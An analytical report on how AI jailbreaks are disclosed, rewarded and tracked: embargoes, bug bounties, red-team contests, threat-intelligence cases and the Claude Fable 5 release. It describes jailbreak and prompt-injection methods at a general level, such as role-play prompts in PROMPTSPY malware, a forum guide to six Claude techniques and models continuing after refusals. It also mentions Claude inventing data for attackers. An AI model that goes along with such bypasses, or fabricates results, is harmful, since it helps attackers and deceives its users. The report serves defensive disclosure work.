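Describing a jailbreak as a software vulnerability can obscure how hard it is to fix. In December 2023 the Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI ChatGPT Improper Input Validation Model Policy Bypass Vulnerability* (2023) described a way to get ChatGPT to discuss people or things in a picture when its policy forbade it. The Zero Day Initiative gave the flaw a CVSS score of 6.5 and attributed it to a failure to properly check the user's text before passing it to the model. In ordinary software, a vendor can often fix such a flaw by adding the missing check, but no known check catches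 every prompt that could jailbreak a language model. Zou and colleagues doubted that developers could ever fully patch the kind of attack they had found.

Other people may also find the jailbreak during the embargo. Anthropic expected this with many-shot jailbreaking, and Zou and colleagues made the same argument about their strings. *ADVERSA* (2026), which reports jailbreaks in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, took the reasoning further and gave the companies no notice, on the grounds that the general techniques were already widely known.

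### What a time limit can still achieve

*ADVERSA* withholds its exact prompts because they could help attackers, but this reasoning overlooks that the companies could have used the same prompts to train their classifiers. Peng and colleagues found that one example of a known strategy was enough to block most similar attacks. A private report would have taken little effort and given the companies a start.

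An embargo of two or three weeks could be enough for many jailbreaks, compared with the usual 90 days for software. Anthropic expected to need one to ten days to fix most jailbreaks of the kind its classifiers could learn to recognise. *SoK* (2026) examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives software vendors 120 days, and found that the median time from report to release for fixed flaws was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. A shorter embargo would also leave less time for somebody else to find the jailbreak independently, the problem that made Stanley consider shorter embargoes for software flaws found with AI. When an attack exposes a basic weakness that will take months to address, the finder can publish a general description on time and keep the working prompts private for longer, much as Davies and colleagues did.

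The named cases only weakly support this argument. OpenAI had a few days' notice of Zou and colleagues' strings, and one of the strings still worked on ChatGPT when the paper came out. OpenAI had 45 days' notice of Time Bandit and had made some change by the time CERT/CC published. But the two attacks were very different, and OpenAI may also have become better at responding between 2023 and 2025. Nobody has compared similar jailbreaks disclosed with different amounts of notice.

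Deadlines can also distort the order in which developers fix jailbreaks. Suppose a developer knows of a mild jailbreak that a researcher will publish in five days and a severe one that another researcher has reported without setting a date. The developer can avoid embarrassment by fixing the mild one first, even if the severe one is more likely to cause serious harm that week. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected company at the same time and set a limited embargo. If the clearinghouse based deadlines on its grades, more dangerous jailbreaks would have earlier deadlines.

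### Shared channels for reporting

Some arrangements for warning several companies at once already exist. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). Its page *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks as an example of a vulnerability that members can share.

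In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response serve different purposes, and that a system that confused them might be too broad to act on or too narrow for proper oversight. In June its director, Meserole (2026), described the private channel that members use to share information in testimony to a congressional subcommittee. Companies may well share more when they know that regulators and journalists won't see what they share. But outsiders can't tell how often members warn each other about jailbreaks or how quickly they act on the warnings, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to publish information about how much they use the channel.

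The agreement also doesn't cover every company that needs the warnings. DeepSeek, Mistral and SpaceXAI are not members, although Inception affected chatbots from all three.

FLARE-AI is a free tool that anyone can use to report flaws in any general-purpose AI system. It grew out of a 2024 workshop on independent testing. In March 2025, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presented a paper by 34 authors that called for shared reporting systems and better protection for researchers. The team behind the tool then examined 12 existing reporting systems and, according to *FLARE-AI*, gathered input from 49 experts at 32 organisations. The team found that people often didn't know where to send a report, and that the groups receiving reports rarely passed them on.

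A finder fills in one form, and FLARE-AI turns the answers into a standard, machine-readable report. The finder then chooses where to send it, such as AI developers, government agencies or CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, a report sent to CERT/CC enters VINCE, its online system for coordinating software flaws, where its staff and a specialist AI team review it. If they think the flaw warrants it, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that have built products on the same models. They can also publish a note and assign a CVE number.

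This would have spared Kuszmar some of his search for a contact at OpenAI, but it wouldn't have made any company answer him. When *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the tool's release on 1 July 2026, the tool could deliver reports only to the few organisations that had agreed to receive them.

FLARE-AI is likely to be most useful for jailbreaks that are still private. CERT/CC has a policy on flaws that are already public, under which it would normally decline a report of a viral jailbreak prompt for a single chatbot. The developer would then have to decide how urgent the jailbreak was without CERT/CC's help.

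## Bug bounties, public contests and the terms of reporting

Some AI companies pay people to attack their models and report what they find. Payment gives a researcher a reason to tell the company about a jailbreak before telling anyone else. The company decides what it will pay for, who may take part and what they may say afterwards. Those decisions affect which jailbreaks it hears about and how much pressure outsiders can put on it to fix them.

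### How bounties and contests work

A bug bounty pays people who report flaws. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes one for jailbreaks. Researchers apply, and those Anthropic accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement and join through HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programmes. Anthropic gives them a set of harmful biology questions and free access to its latest model, protected by the same classifiers that customers face. They look for one technique that draws out detailed answers across the set. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy using an internal rubric, and pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak.

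In a public contest, many people attack the same targets during a set period, often with prizes for speed or for the number of successes. They work on the organiser's platform, so the organiser has a record of every attempt, including failures, and can warn developers before publishing anything.

### What the contests found

DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, hosted an early contest in August 2023. According to the organisers' report, published the following April, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight companies' language models. Each person had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. The short sessions made the contest better suited to finding mistakes that ordinary users could cause than to finding jailbreaks that take days to develop.

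Anthropic set a harder task in February 2025, when it let the public attack its Constitutional Classifiers for a week. Contestants had to get answers to eight forbidden questions. By Anthropic's count, 339 people took part and four answered all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The company paid out $55,000. Invited testers had earlier spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a stricter version of the system without finding a universal jailbreak, but that version also refused far more harmless requests. The results don't show whether the public was better at finding jailbreaks or had an easier target. Anthropic described the broad kinds of technique that worked, and later ran a private bounty on an updated version of the classifiers before deploying it.

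The largest of the three contests tested AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or buying things. The security company Gray Swan ran it with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against each of the 22 models. The prize pool was $171,800, less than $3 per successful attack. An automated judge assessed the entries first, and contestants could appeal to human experts.

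Contestants could attack an agent directly, by persuading it to break its rules as in an ordinary jailbreak. They could also use an indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in something the agent would read, such as a web page. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. When the goal was to make the agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. A developer that set its priorities by the chatbot screenshots people post online could easily have missed the more successful kind of attack.

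The organisers also hid which company's model each contestant was attacking. This probably made the comparison fairer, because contestants couldn't single out a famous model. But OpenAI's o3 was added late, which may have raised its measured attack success rate, perhaps because contestants had already practised for weeks.

Gray Swan and its partners then built a benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks and tested it on 19 models. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of tasks with one attempt per task, and most came close to 100% with ten. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too, so those attacks are a sensible place for developers to start. The organisers described common attack strategies in the paper but planned a private leaderboard, partly to stop developers from tuning their models to known attacks.

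A later contest allowed only indirect attacks, which counted as successful if the agent did something harmful without the user noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in 272,000 attempts by 464 people. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. About 3% of attempts succeeded in both this contest and the earlier one, but the tasks differed too much to show whether defences had improved.

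Gray Swan has since made the contest a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Repeated rounds can show whether old attacks still work on new models. Reflection is also helping to fund a three-week public bounty on indirect attacks against agents as companies deploy them.

### Who may take part and what they may publish

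OpenAI has changed its biology bounty several times. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to make ChatGPT agent answer ten biology and chemistry questions with a single jailbreak prompt. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. That August, OpenAI (2025) offered the same rewards for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the test to five biology questions in April 2026.

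In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward to $50,000. It also announced that GPT-5.5 would go out of scope after 27 July. From then on, a jailbreak that worked only on GPT-5.5 would earn nothing, even if people still used it.

Anthropic has also raised its rewards. An earlier programme offered up to $15,000, less than half the current maximum. The table compares Anthropic's two current programmes with OpenAI's.

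| | OpenAI biology bounty | Anthropic biology bounty | Anthropic cyber channel for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Applicants OpenAI accepts | Applicants Anthropic accepts | Anyone |
| What it covers | Universal jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Cyber jailbreaks |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 | None |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the finder may publish | No findings without consent | Only that the programme exists and that they took part, unless Anthropic consents | The findings, once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic |
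| May the finder tell other affected developers? | Not clearly | Not without consent | Yes |

The two paid programmes require secrecy, and the open one is unpaid. A researcher with a serious cyber jailbreak must therefore work for free or look for a buyer elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's own warning that a malicious researcher may have an incentive to sell a jailbreak on the black market if no legitimate channel pays well.

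OpenAI's payments for ordinary software flaws give some idea of how much it values jailbreaks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports base rewards of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in OpenAI's main products and $100,000 for exceptional ones, before bonuses. OpenAI can therefore pay more for a universal biology jailbreak than for most critical software flaws, but less than for exceptional ones.

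### Developers that exclude jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic keep jailbreaks out of their general bounties. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public programme for AI safety problems, including prompt injections that hijack a user's agent at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). The programme excluded jailbreaks, and gave rude language and easily searchable information as examples of results it would not pay for. OpenAI runs separate private campaigns for particular harms, such as help with biological weapons.

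Anthropic's May 2026 policy for its public software bounty also excludes jailbreaks, but gives an email address for reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the paid programmes has nowhere to safely disclose a jailbreak concerning chemical or biological weapons. Their worry about safety is still reasonable, because researchers may not be sure whether Anthropic's promise not to take legal action against people who follow its bounty policy covers research the bounty excludes.

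According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI have no jailbreak bounty and exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they run. Google regards fixing jailbreaks as long-term work, so it thinks a disclosure programme is the wrong solution and relies on its in-product reporting tools.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools. A thumbs-down button offered labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" but no acknowledgement and no way to track the report. A form for unlawful content carried a warning that Google might take no action. Both were designed for reporting a bad answer and had no place to explain the technique that produced it.

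SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to a safety email address. In October 2025, when the company was called xAI, Barton-Cooper sent a report to that address and received only an automated reply. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. One case doesn't show how the company treats reports in general, but a finder who gets no further response has no good way to decide whether to wait, write again or warn the public.

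Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may ignore such reports because they fear being sued. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that records of a model's risks could help someone prove negligence. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that it explains xAI's silence. Ignoring the email also carries a legal risk, because the sender can use their copy to show that the company received a warning.

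### How much secrecy is justified

The case for secrecy is strong while a dangerous jailbreak still works. Someone who wanted to build a weapon could copy the technique, collect the model's answers before the developer blocked it, and keep those answers after the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but object that the agreements also prevent people from discussing jailbreaks that no longer work.

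Anthropic's biology programme forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without permission. Some caution is reasonable after a fix, because an old prompt may help an attacker write a variant that the patch misses, and the same technique may still work on another company's model. These are reasons to hide the prompt and its harmful answers, but they don't explain why a researcher shouldn't be able to say that a serious jailbreak existed and how long the company took to fix it.

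The second risk is also a reason to let people who find jailbreaks warn other developers, which the current agreements may not allow. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on both Claude and ChatGPT might have to choose which company to tell, leaving the other company's users exposed.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements that would still keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period, and could tell governments and other affected developers sooner.

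Strict secrecy may also deter some of the people developers want to recruit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Hacker News users were largely critical of the terms for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, and one who was interested in the subject thought the agreement was a lot to ask. Forum comments are weak evidence of how many skilled researchers stay away. Still, many jailbreakers already publish on X, and an agreement can't keep a jailbreak secret if its finder refuses to sign.

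### The proposed clearinghouse

The independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would grade jailbreaks and warn developers about them under an embargo. It would accept reports all year, check senders' identities, and bring in outside experts to help grade the jailbreaks. It would also notify the relevant government bodies, and developers could share examples through it to train their classifiers.

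After the embargo, the clearinghouse would help finders publish their work and pay them from a fund that developers support. It would also publish figures on how common and severe jailbreaks were and how long each developer took to fix them. CERT/CC already does similar work for software, and the reporting tool FLARE-AI can send it reports about AI.

Independent grading would deal with a conflict of interest. Developers currently judge reports against rubrics that outsiders usually can't see, and a company that advertises its model's resistance to jailbreaks has an incentive to grade a successful jailbreak as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to publish their rubrics now and, where possible, allow appeals to an independent expert, because neither step requires a new organisation.

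The clearinghouse would need strong security, because holding working jailbreaks for many companies in one place would make it an attractive target for thieves. Companies could refuse to join, and because the clearinghouse would depend on money from those it graded, it would need funding that they couldn't withdraw after an embarrassing grade. Publishing time-to-fix figures would be useful even without these protections.

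### How the terms affect the order of fixes

A developer can fix only the jailbreaks it knows about, so a bounty's scope affects which ones get fixed even before anyone ranks the reports. Before releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had outside testers look for jailbreaks. The company said they found no universal ones in over 1,000 hours (Claims Journal, 2026).

That result is encouraging but leaves a lot of room for undiscovered jailbreaks. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in *t* hours is

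$$P(0)=e^{-\lambda t}$$

If testers found an average of one jailbreak per 1,000 hours, they would still have a 37% chance of finding none in a given 1,000 hours. Once a popular model is public, people may spend that much time attacking it in a single day.

The test also counted only universal jailbreaks. 0DIN, a company that sells AI security services and collects jailbreaks from outside researchers, reports that 11 techniques in its catalogue worked on Fable 5 before Anthropic suspended access, and that 130 had worked on Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies could be right, because a technique could work on one of 0DIN's tests without being universal. A developer that relied only on a universal-jailbreak bounty might know very little about the narrower techniques already in circulation.

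Developers also have to decide which jailbreaks are harmless enough to leave unfixed. Anthropic does not try to stop people from extracting Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model, because it publishes those instructions itself. A viral post revealing them might look like a serious breach but would not need a fix.

Requiring jailbreaks to be new can leave a more serious gap in reporting. Anthropic says one aim of its biology programme is to encourage people to report publicly available jailbreaks through one legitimate channel, but the payment it advertises is for new ones. Someone who notices a dangerous prompt on a forum may therefore earn nothing by reporting it. The bounty could give people the least reason to report the jailbreaks that are easiest to find, so Anthropic also has to watch the forums itself.

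Secrecy makes it harder for the finder of a jailbreak to press for a fix. A researcher who has signed a permanent secrecy agreement can't set a publication date, the way CERT/CC does, or tell customers that the company is being slow. This can protect a developer from having to rush out a fix for a mild jailbreak. But a severe private jailbreak then has to compete for priority with public ones that keep embarrassing the company.

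Anthropic's open channel gives finders more influence, although they must still coordinate the publication date with the company. Anthropic promised to build a team to watch its main jailbreak channels around the clock, and to start deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. Outsiders could check such promises if developers published when each jailbreak was reported, how severe it was and when it was fixed. An entry showing that a severe biology jailbreak had gone unfixed for 60 days would put pressure on the developer and give attackers very little help.

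## Signs that a jailbreak is in real use

Evidence that a jailbreak is exploited in the wild, as the term is used for software flaws, would show that someone with a harmful purpose tried it and got help the model should have refused. A hobbyist who gets a forbidden answer for fun wouldn't count, and neither would a criminal whose prompt the model refused.

### Who can see the signs

Outsiders can see some signs of real use, but the most informative ones are usually in the developer's private records.

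| Sign | Who can see it | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of a known prompt in a model's logs | The developer | Whether the users are attackers, testers or curious readers |
| Suspended accounts | The developer, and readers of the cases it publishes | How many people used the accounts, and whether they used a jailbreak |
| A jailbreak prompt inside captured malware | Any security company with a copy | How many victims there are |
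| Offers on criminal forums | Security companies and police who watch the forums | Whether the product works and anyone has bought it |
| Reuse in contests | The organiser | Whether anyone uses it outside the contest |
| Posts and votes | Anyone | What people did with the answers |
| Confirmed harm | Police, victims and researchers, often much later | Whether the attacker needed a jailbreak |

Logs are especially useful because they contain both the prompt and the model's answer. A developer can search them for near-copies of a known jailbreak, much as Shen and colleagues did with forum prompts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Google's Gemini reveal its full internal reasoning, which Google's systems recognised in real time. The senders apparently wanted to copy Gemini's abilities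 rather than get dangerous help, but a similar search could track a jailbreak.

Attackers can make such searches harder. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that a group linked to China was using software that pools accounts at several AI companies. This pooling can hide an individual user's pattern of requests. Another group tried a script that automatically registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. The number of suspended accounts is therefore a poor measure of the number of attackers, because one group may go through dozens of accounts and many people may share one.

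Some attackers use other people's accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a victim's API key (a code that lets software use an AI model) and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Confirmed harm is the most serious sign, but it often can't be traced to a jailbreak. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on research by Tech Against Terrorism, reports that the organisation has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which people used AI as an assistant, and links them to more than 70 deaths. The article also describes a test of 27 models in which about a third of the answers gave real help with terrorist activity, although the testers used no jailbreaks. The models fulfilled 17% of requests when the testers stated a harmful purpose, and 42% when they claimed to be researchers.

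Falsely claiming to be a researcher is arguably a very simple jailbreak, but it has no distinctive wording to search for. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, also reports that a convincing conversation is often enough to get a dangerous answer. A developer that searched only for known jailbreaks would miss these cases.

### Public jailbreaks in threat reports

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) described attackers' jailbreak attempts as basic and reliant on publicly available prompts. Computer Weekly reports that Google had seen only a "handful" of such attempts. In one case, a state-backed group pasted public jailbreak prompts into Gemini and added basic coding instructions. Gemini wrote code to convert data from one format to another, but refused when asked to do the same in a different programming language.

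This is direct evidence that a state-backed group copied public jailbreaks, but weak evidence that the jailbreaks were dangerous, because the code Gemini provided was routine. According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, state-backed groups from more than 20 countries misused Gemini, but Google found that attackers had failed to discover new techniques or vulnerabilities. The findings also concern models from before 2025, which were much less capable than today's.

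By November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) had reported that attackers were starting to use malware that calls an AI model while it runs. Some of this malware doesn't need a jailbreak, so a patch for a public jailbreak wouldn't affect it. For example, Google's February 2026 report described HONESTCUE, which asked Gemini for pieces of code that looked harmless on their own and then used them to download and run other malware.

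The February report also describes a failed attempt. A China-based group that Google calls UNC795 used Gemini several days a week to fix its code and do research. When the group tried to create capabilities that Google's policy forbids, it triggered Gemini's safeguards and the model did not comply. Google disabled the group's accounts. Such failures rarely become public, so published cases may make jailbreaks look more successful than they are.

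PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones, is closer to a confirmed case of exploitation. It contains a fixed prompt that gives Gemini an innocent role to get past its safety filters, then has it work out where to tap or swipe on the victim's screen. Outside security companies could find this prompt by examining the malware, without access to Google's logs. Google disabled the attacker's accounts and other resources, and found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its app store. Google didn't say how many victims there were or connect the prompt to a public jailbreak.

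State-backed groups were still using simple role-play in 2026. Google's May report describes one that was looking for flaws in routers and told Gemini to act as a security expert. Google also wrote that attackers had not achieved a breakthrough in bypassing the core security of leading models. That is reassuring about sophisticated attacks, but attackers don't need a breakthrough if a simple false story gets them useful help.

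Even when a model complies, its answer may be useless. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings to the attackers and sometimes invented data, including login details that didn't work. The attackers had to check everything it told them. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, so these errors are a weak reason to expect future attacks to fail.

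A report on misuse can confirm that attackers used a model without helping anyone decide which jailbreak to fix. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models apart from one case of illicit copying. The report describes a Russian espionage operation in detail. Microsoft had reported in July on one part of that operation, the theft of data through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic's account explains how the attackers used AI at each stage, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data, but not how they got past Claude's refusals.

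Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, so the number of published cases is a poor estimate of how often criminals misuse Claude.

### Jailbreaks for sale and in training camps

Some criminals sell access to a jailbroken model, so their customers don't need to know how to jailbreak it. The makers of Xanthorox advertised it as a custom AI that ran on its own servers and could write malware, but Google found that it relied on commercial models, including Gemini. Google shut down the accounts and projects it identified. In this case, a developer could cut off a whole group of users by finding the accounts behind one service.

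*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes a seller in more detail. Maor's employer, the security company Cato Networks, watched a Russian-speaking user called Trim on a criminal forum. Trim posted a free guide to six jailbreak techniques for Claude Opus on 13 March 2026, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* gives the date as 31 March. On 21 June he advertised AI Pentest Checker, an automated service that looks for website weaknesses. It used Claude Opus 4.8 for the most serious findings, another AI model to write reports, and 14 conventional scanning tools.

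Trim evidently thought his techniques were good enough to build a product on, and another forum user said they worked. But Maor names no buyer or victim, and the claim that one technique worked 90% of the time came from Trim himself. When the product launched, he was offering free access to 50 testers and still looking for partners to help him make money from it. The case is good evidence that criminals were sharing and marketing jailbreaks, but it doesn't confirm that anyone used them in an attack.

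Maor also puts great weight on Trim's use of a leaked system prompt from Claude Fable 5, arguing that it reveals the model's rules. This seems overstated, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and runs its classifiers separately from them. Trim's guide was the more useful warning because it was on the forum for up to 100 days before the product appeared, so anyone watching had time to send the techniques to Anthropic.

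Jailbreaks can also spread in person. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises a study by Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich, who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria. Former members of one faction described sessions between 2023 and 2025 in which foreign instructors taught commanders to prompt and jailbreak chatbots. Between 30 and 50 people attended one session. ADF Magazine reports that the instructors also supplied laptops, encrypted internet connections and online accounts.

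Both factions set up specialist AI units. When a chatbot refused a request, trained members tried to work around the refusal, asked the instructors for help or switched to another account. Former members said AI had helped the group make more powerful explosives and plan attacks with fewer fighters.

These accounts are stronger evidence of harmful intent than forum posts, but they rely on people's memories. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible, or test the methods against the latest safeguards. HSToday's summary also doesn't identify the jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether the instructors copied them from public forums or developed their own. A developer that measured danger by public attention would have seen no sign of the training.

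Outsiders can sometimes see extremists sharing techniques. DW reports that researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that counters online threats, saw extremists exchanging prompts and links to chatbot conversations on Telegram.

### Why jailbreaks have no KEV or EPSS

KEV, the catalogue of exploited software flaws, and EPSS, which forecasts exploitation, both rely on CVE numbers so that everyone refers to the same flaw. Jailbreaks have no comparable identifier in general use. In its May 2026 report, Google classified attackers' role-play prompts using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks involving AI. The code it used, AML.T0054, means "LLM Jailbreak" and doesn't distinguish one jailbreak from another, so it is of little help in setting priorities.

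A more precise catalogue would need a rule for when a reworded prompt counts as a new jailbreak. If every wording had its own entry, anyone could create hundreds in an afternoon. A single entry for all role-play prompts would always be in use, so it wouldn't help companies choose which prompt to fix first. Grouping prompts that the same classifier update can block might be a workable compromise, though the groups could differ between companies because their classifiers differ.

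A catalogue of jailbreaks would also keep growing. Resilient Cyber cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. New software flaws keep appearing too, so this alone doesn't make a catalogue pointless.

Access to evidence is a bigger obstacle. EPSS uses data from several organisations that can observe attacks across many networks, including GreyNoise and Shadowserver. Nobody outside an AI company can watch its users' prompts in the same way, and each company sees only its own. In May, Google reported finding an attack program that criminals had written for a previously unknown software flaw. Google was highly confident that they had used AI, partly because the program contained an invented CVSS score, but didn't think they had used Gemini. It could therefore study the program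 but not the conversation that produced it. The other model's developer might have had the conversation without knowing about the attack.

Developers get no logs from open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. *Guardrails Under Test* points out that users need no account and that the developer can't withdraw the model. Users can also remove the model's safeguards instead of jailbreaking it. Two models altered this way complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests in Tech Against Terrorism's test. Trim's guide recommended such a model for cases where Claude refused. If near-copies of a jailbreak disappear from Claude's logs, the fix may have worked, or the attackers may have moved to a model that nobody can monitor.

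Existing lists of AI incidents don't solve this, because they record events and harms, not techniques. For example, the OECD entry *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026) includes an automated explanation that describes AI's role as "pivotal" in attacks that caused deaths. That is a stronger claim than Juelich makes about Boko Haram, but a developer still can't tell from it which jailbreak to fix.

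### What a list would need

A useful list of exploited jailbreaks would need at least the following for each entry:

- an identifier and a general description of the technique, without a working prompt
- the models and versions on which it works
- the dates when someone first reported it, when it became public and when a fix took effect
- the strongest evidence of use, whether an attempt, a harmful answer or a real attack
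- the kind of harm the users wanted
- a rough number of separate users, excluding known testers
- who supplied the evidence

Recording the strength of the evidence would keep a failed attempt from counting the same as an attack. The state-backed group's case in Google's January 2025 report would be listed as an attempt that produced a harmless answer. Trim's product would be listed as an unconfirmed claim until somebody found a victim or tested it.

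Criminals could also use public entries to learn which jailbreaks are worth copying. KEV reduces this problem by listing only flaws with a clear remedy. Developers could similarly share entries among themselves at first and publish them after deploying fixes.

A forecasting system like EPSS would need more data, including records of jailbreaks that nobody used to cause harm. Without them, researchers could not tell whether a warning sign was more common among dangerous jailbreaks than among others. The data would also have to include how quickly each jailbreak was fixed, since one that a developer blocked within a day might look harmless only because attackers had no time to use it.

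The system would also have to forecast real attacks, not just any use, because almost every famous jailbreak attracts harmless users.

### Updating the exploit likelihood

Suppose a developer has good records of 1,000 past jailbreaks, and attackers used 20 of them in real attacks within 30 days of each one's first report. These figures are invented.

| Past jailbreaks | Used in an attack | Not used | Share used |
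|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 980 | 2.0% |
| Never posted publicly | 8 | 833 | 1.0% |
| Posted publicly | 12 | 147 | 7.5% |
| Posted, and near-copies then rose sharply | 9 | 42 | 17.6% |
| Posted, but near-copies did not rise sharply | 3 | 105 | 2.8% |

When a new report arrives and the developer knows nothing else about it, the exploit likelihood is 2%. If someone then posts the jailbreak publicly, the developer should compare it with other posted jailbreaks, which raises the estimate to 7.5%. If near-copies in the logs then rise sharply, the estimate becomes

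$$\frac{9}{9+42}\approx 17.6\%$$

A developer could easily overreact to the logs. Suppose that, across all 1,000 jailbreaks, near-copies rose for 50% of those that attackers used and 5% of the rest. The rise looks ten times as common among the jailbreaks attackers used, so the developer might multiply the odds after the post, 12 to 147, by ten. That gives 120 to 147, or a likelihood of about 45%.

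This estimate is far too high because it counts some of the evidence twice. A public post leads curious readers to paste the prompt into the model, so near-copies often become more common even when no attacker is interested. Among posted jailbreaks, a sharp rise in near-copies is only about 2.6 times as common for those that attackers used as for those they didn't. The developer could get better evidence by leaving out known testers and checking what other people asked for with the prompt.

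The logs can also show that a viral jailbreak is less urgent than it looks. After the post, it is about eight times as likely to be used in an attack as an unposted jailbreak, but only about three times as likely if the logs don't show a sharp rise in near-copies. In that case, if the two fixes take equally long, a private jailbreak that could do five times as much harm should be fixed first, even if people are still sharing screenshots of the public one.

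## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and its aftermath, June to July 2026

Within days of releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had to answer two claims that people had jailbroken the model. A well-known jailbreaker made one publicly on X, and Anthropic denied that he had shown a jailbreak. Amazon took the other privately to US officials, whose response led Anthropic to withdraw the model from every customer.

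### The release and Pliny's claim

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. That day it also gave a few partners Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had considered existing safeguards insufficient for such a model and had let only a handful of organisations use it.

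In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. It set Fable 5's classifiers to block many more harmless requests than those in any earlier release. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. Testers from the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and private organisations had found no universal jailbreak, though Anthropic thought someone would probably find one eventually.

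Pliny the Liberator, a hacker known for AI jailbreaks, soon announced that he had "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that he claimed to have used several AI agents to get useful answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He posted screenshots and what he said was the model's system prompt.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It had also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got dangerous material past the safeguards. Anthropic believed that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, and that this is possible with nearly all language models but does not disable the separate classifiers.

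Anthropic could check its own logs, which Pliny's readers could not, but it also had an obvious interest in denying the claim. Schneier (2026), by contrast, treated the bypass as a fact in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*.

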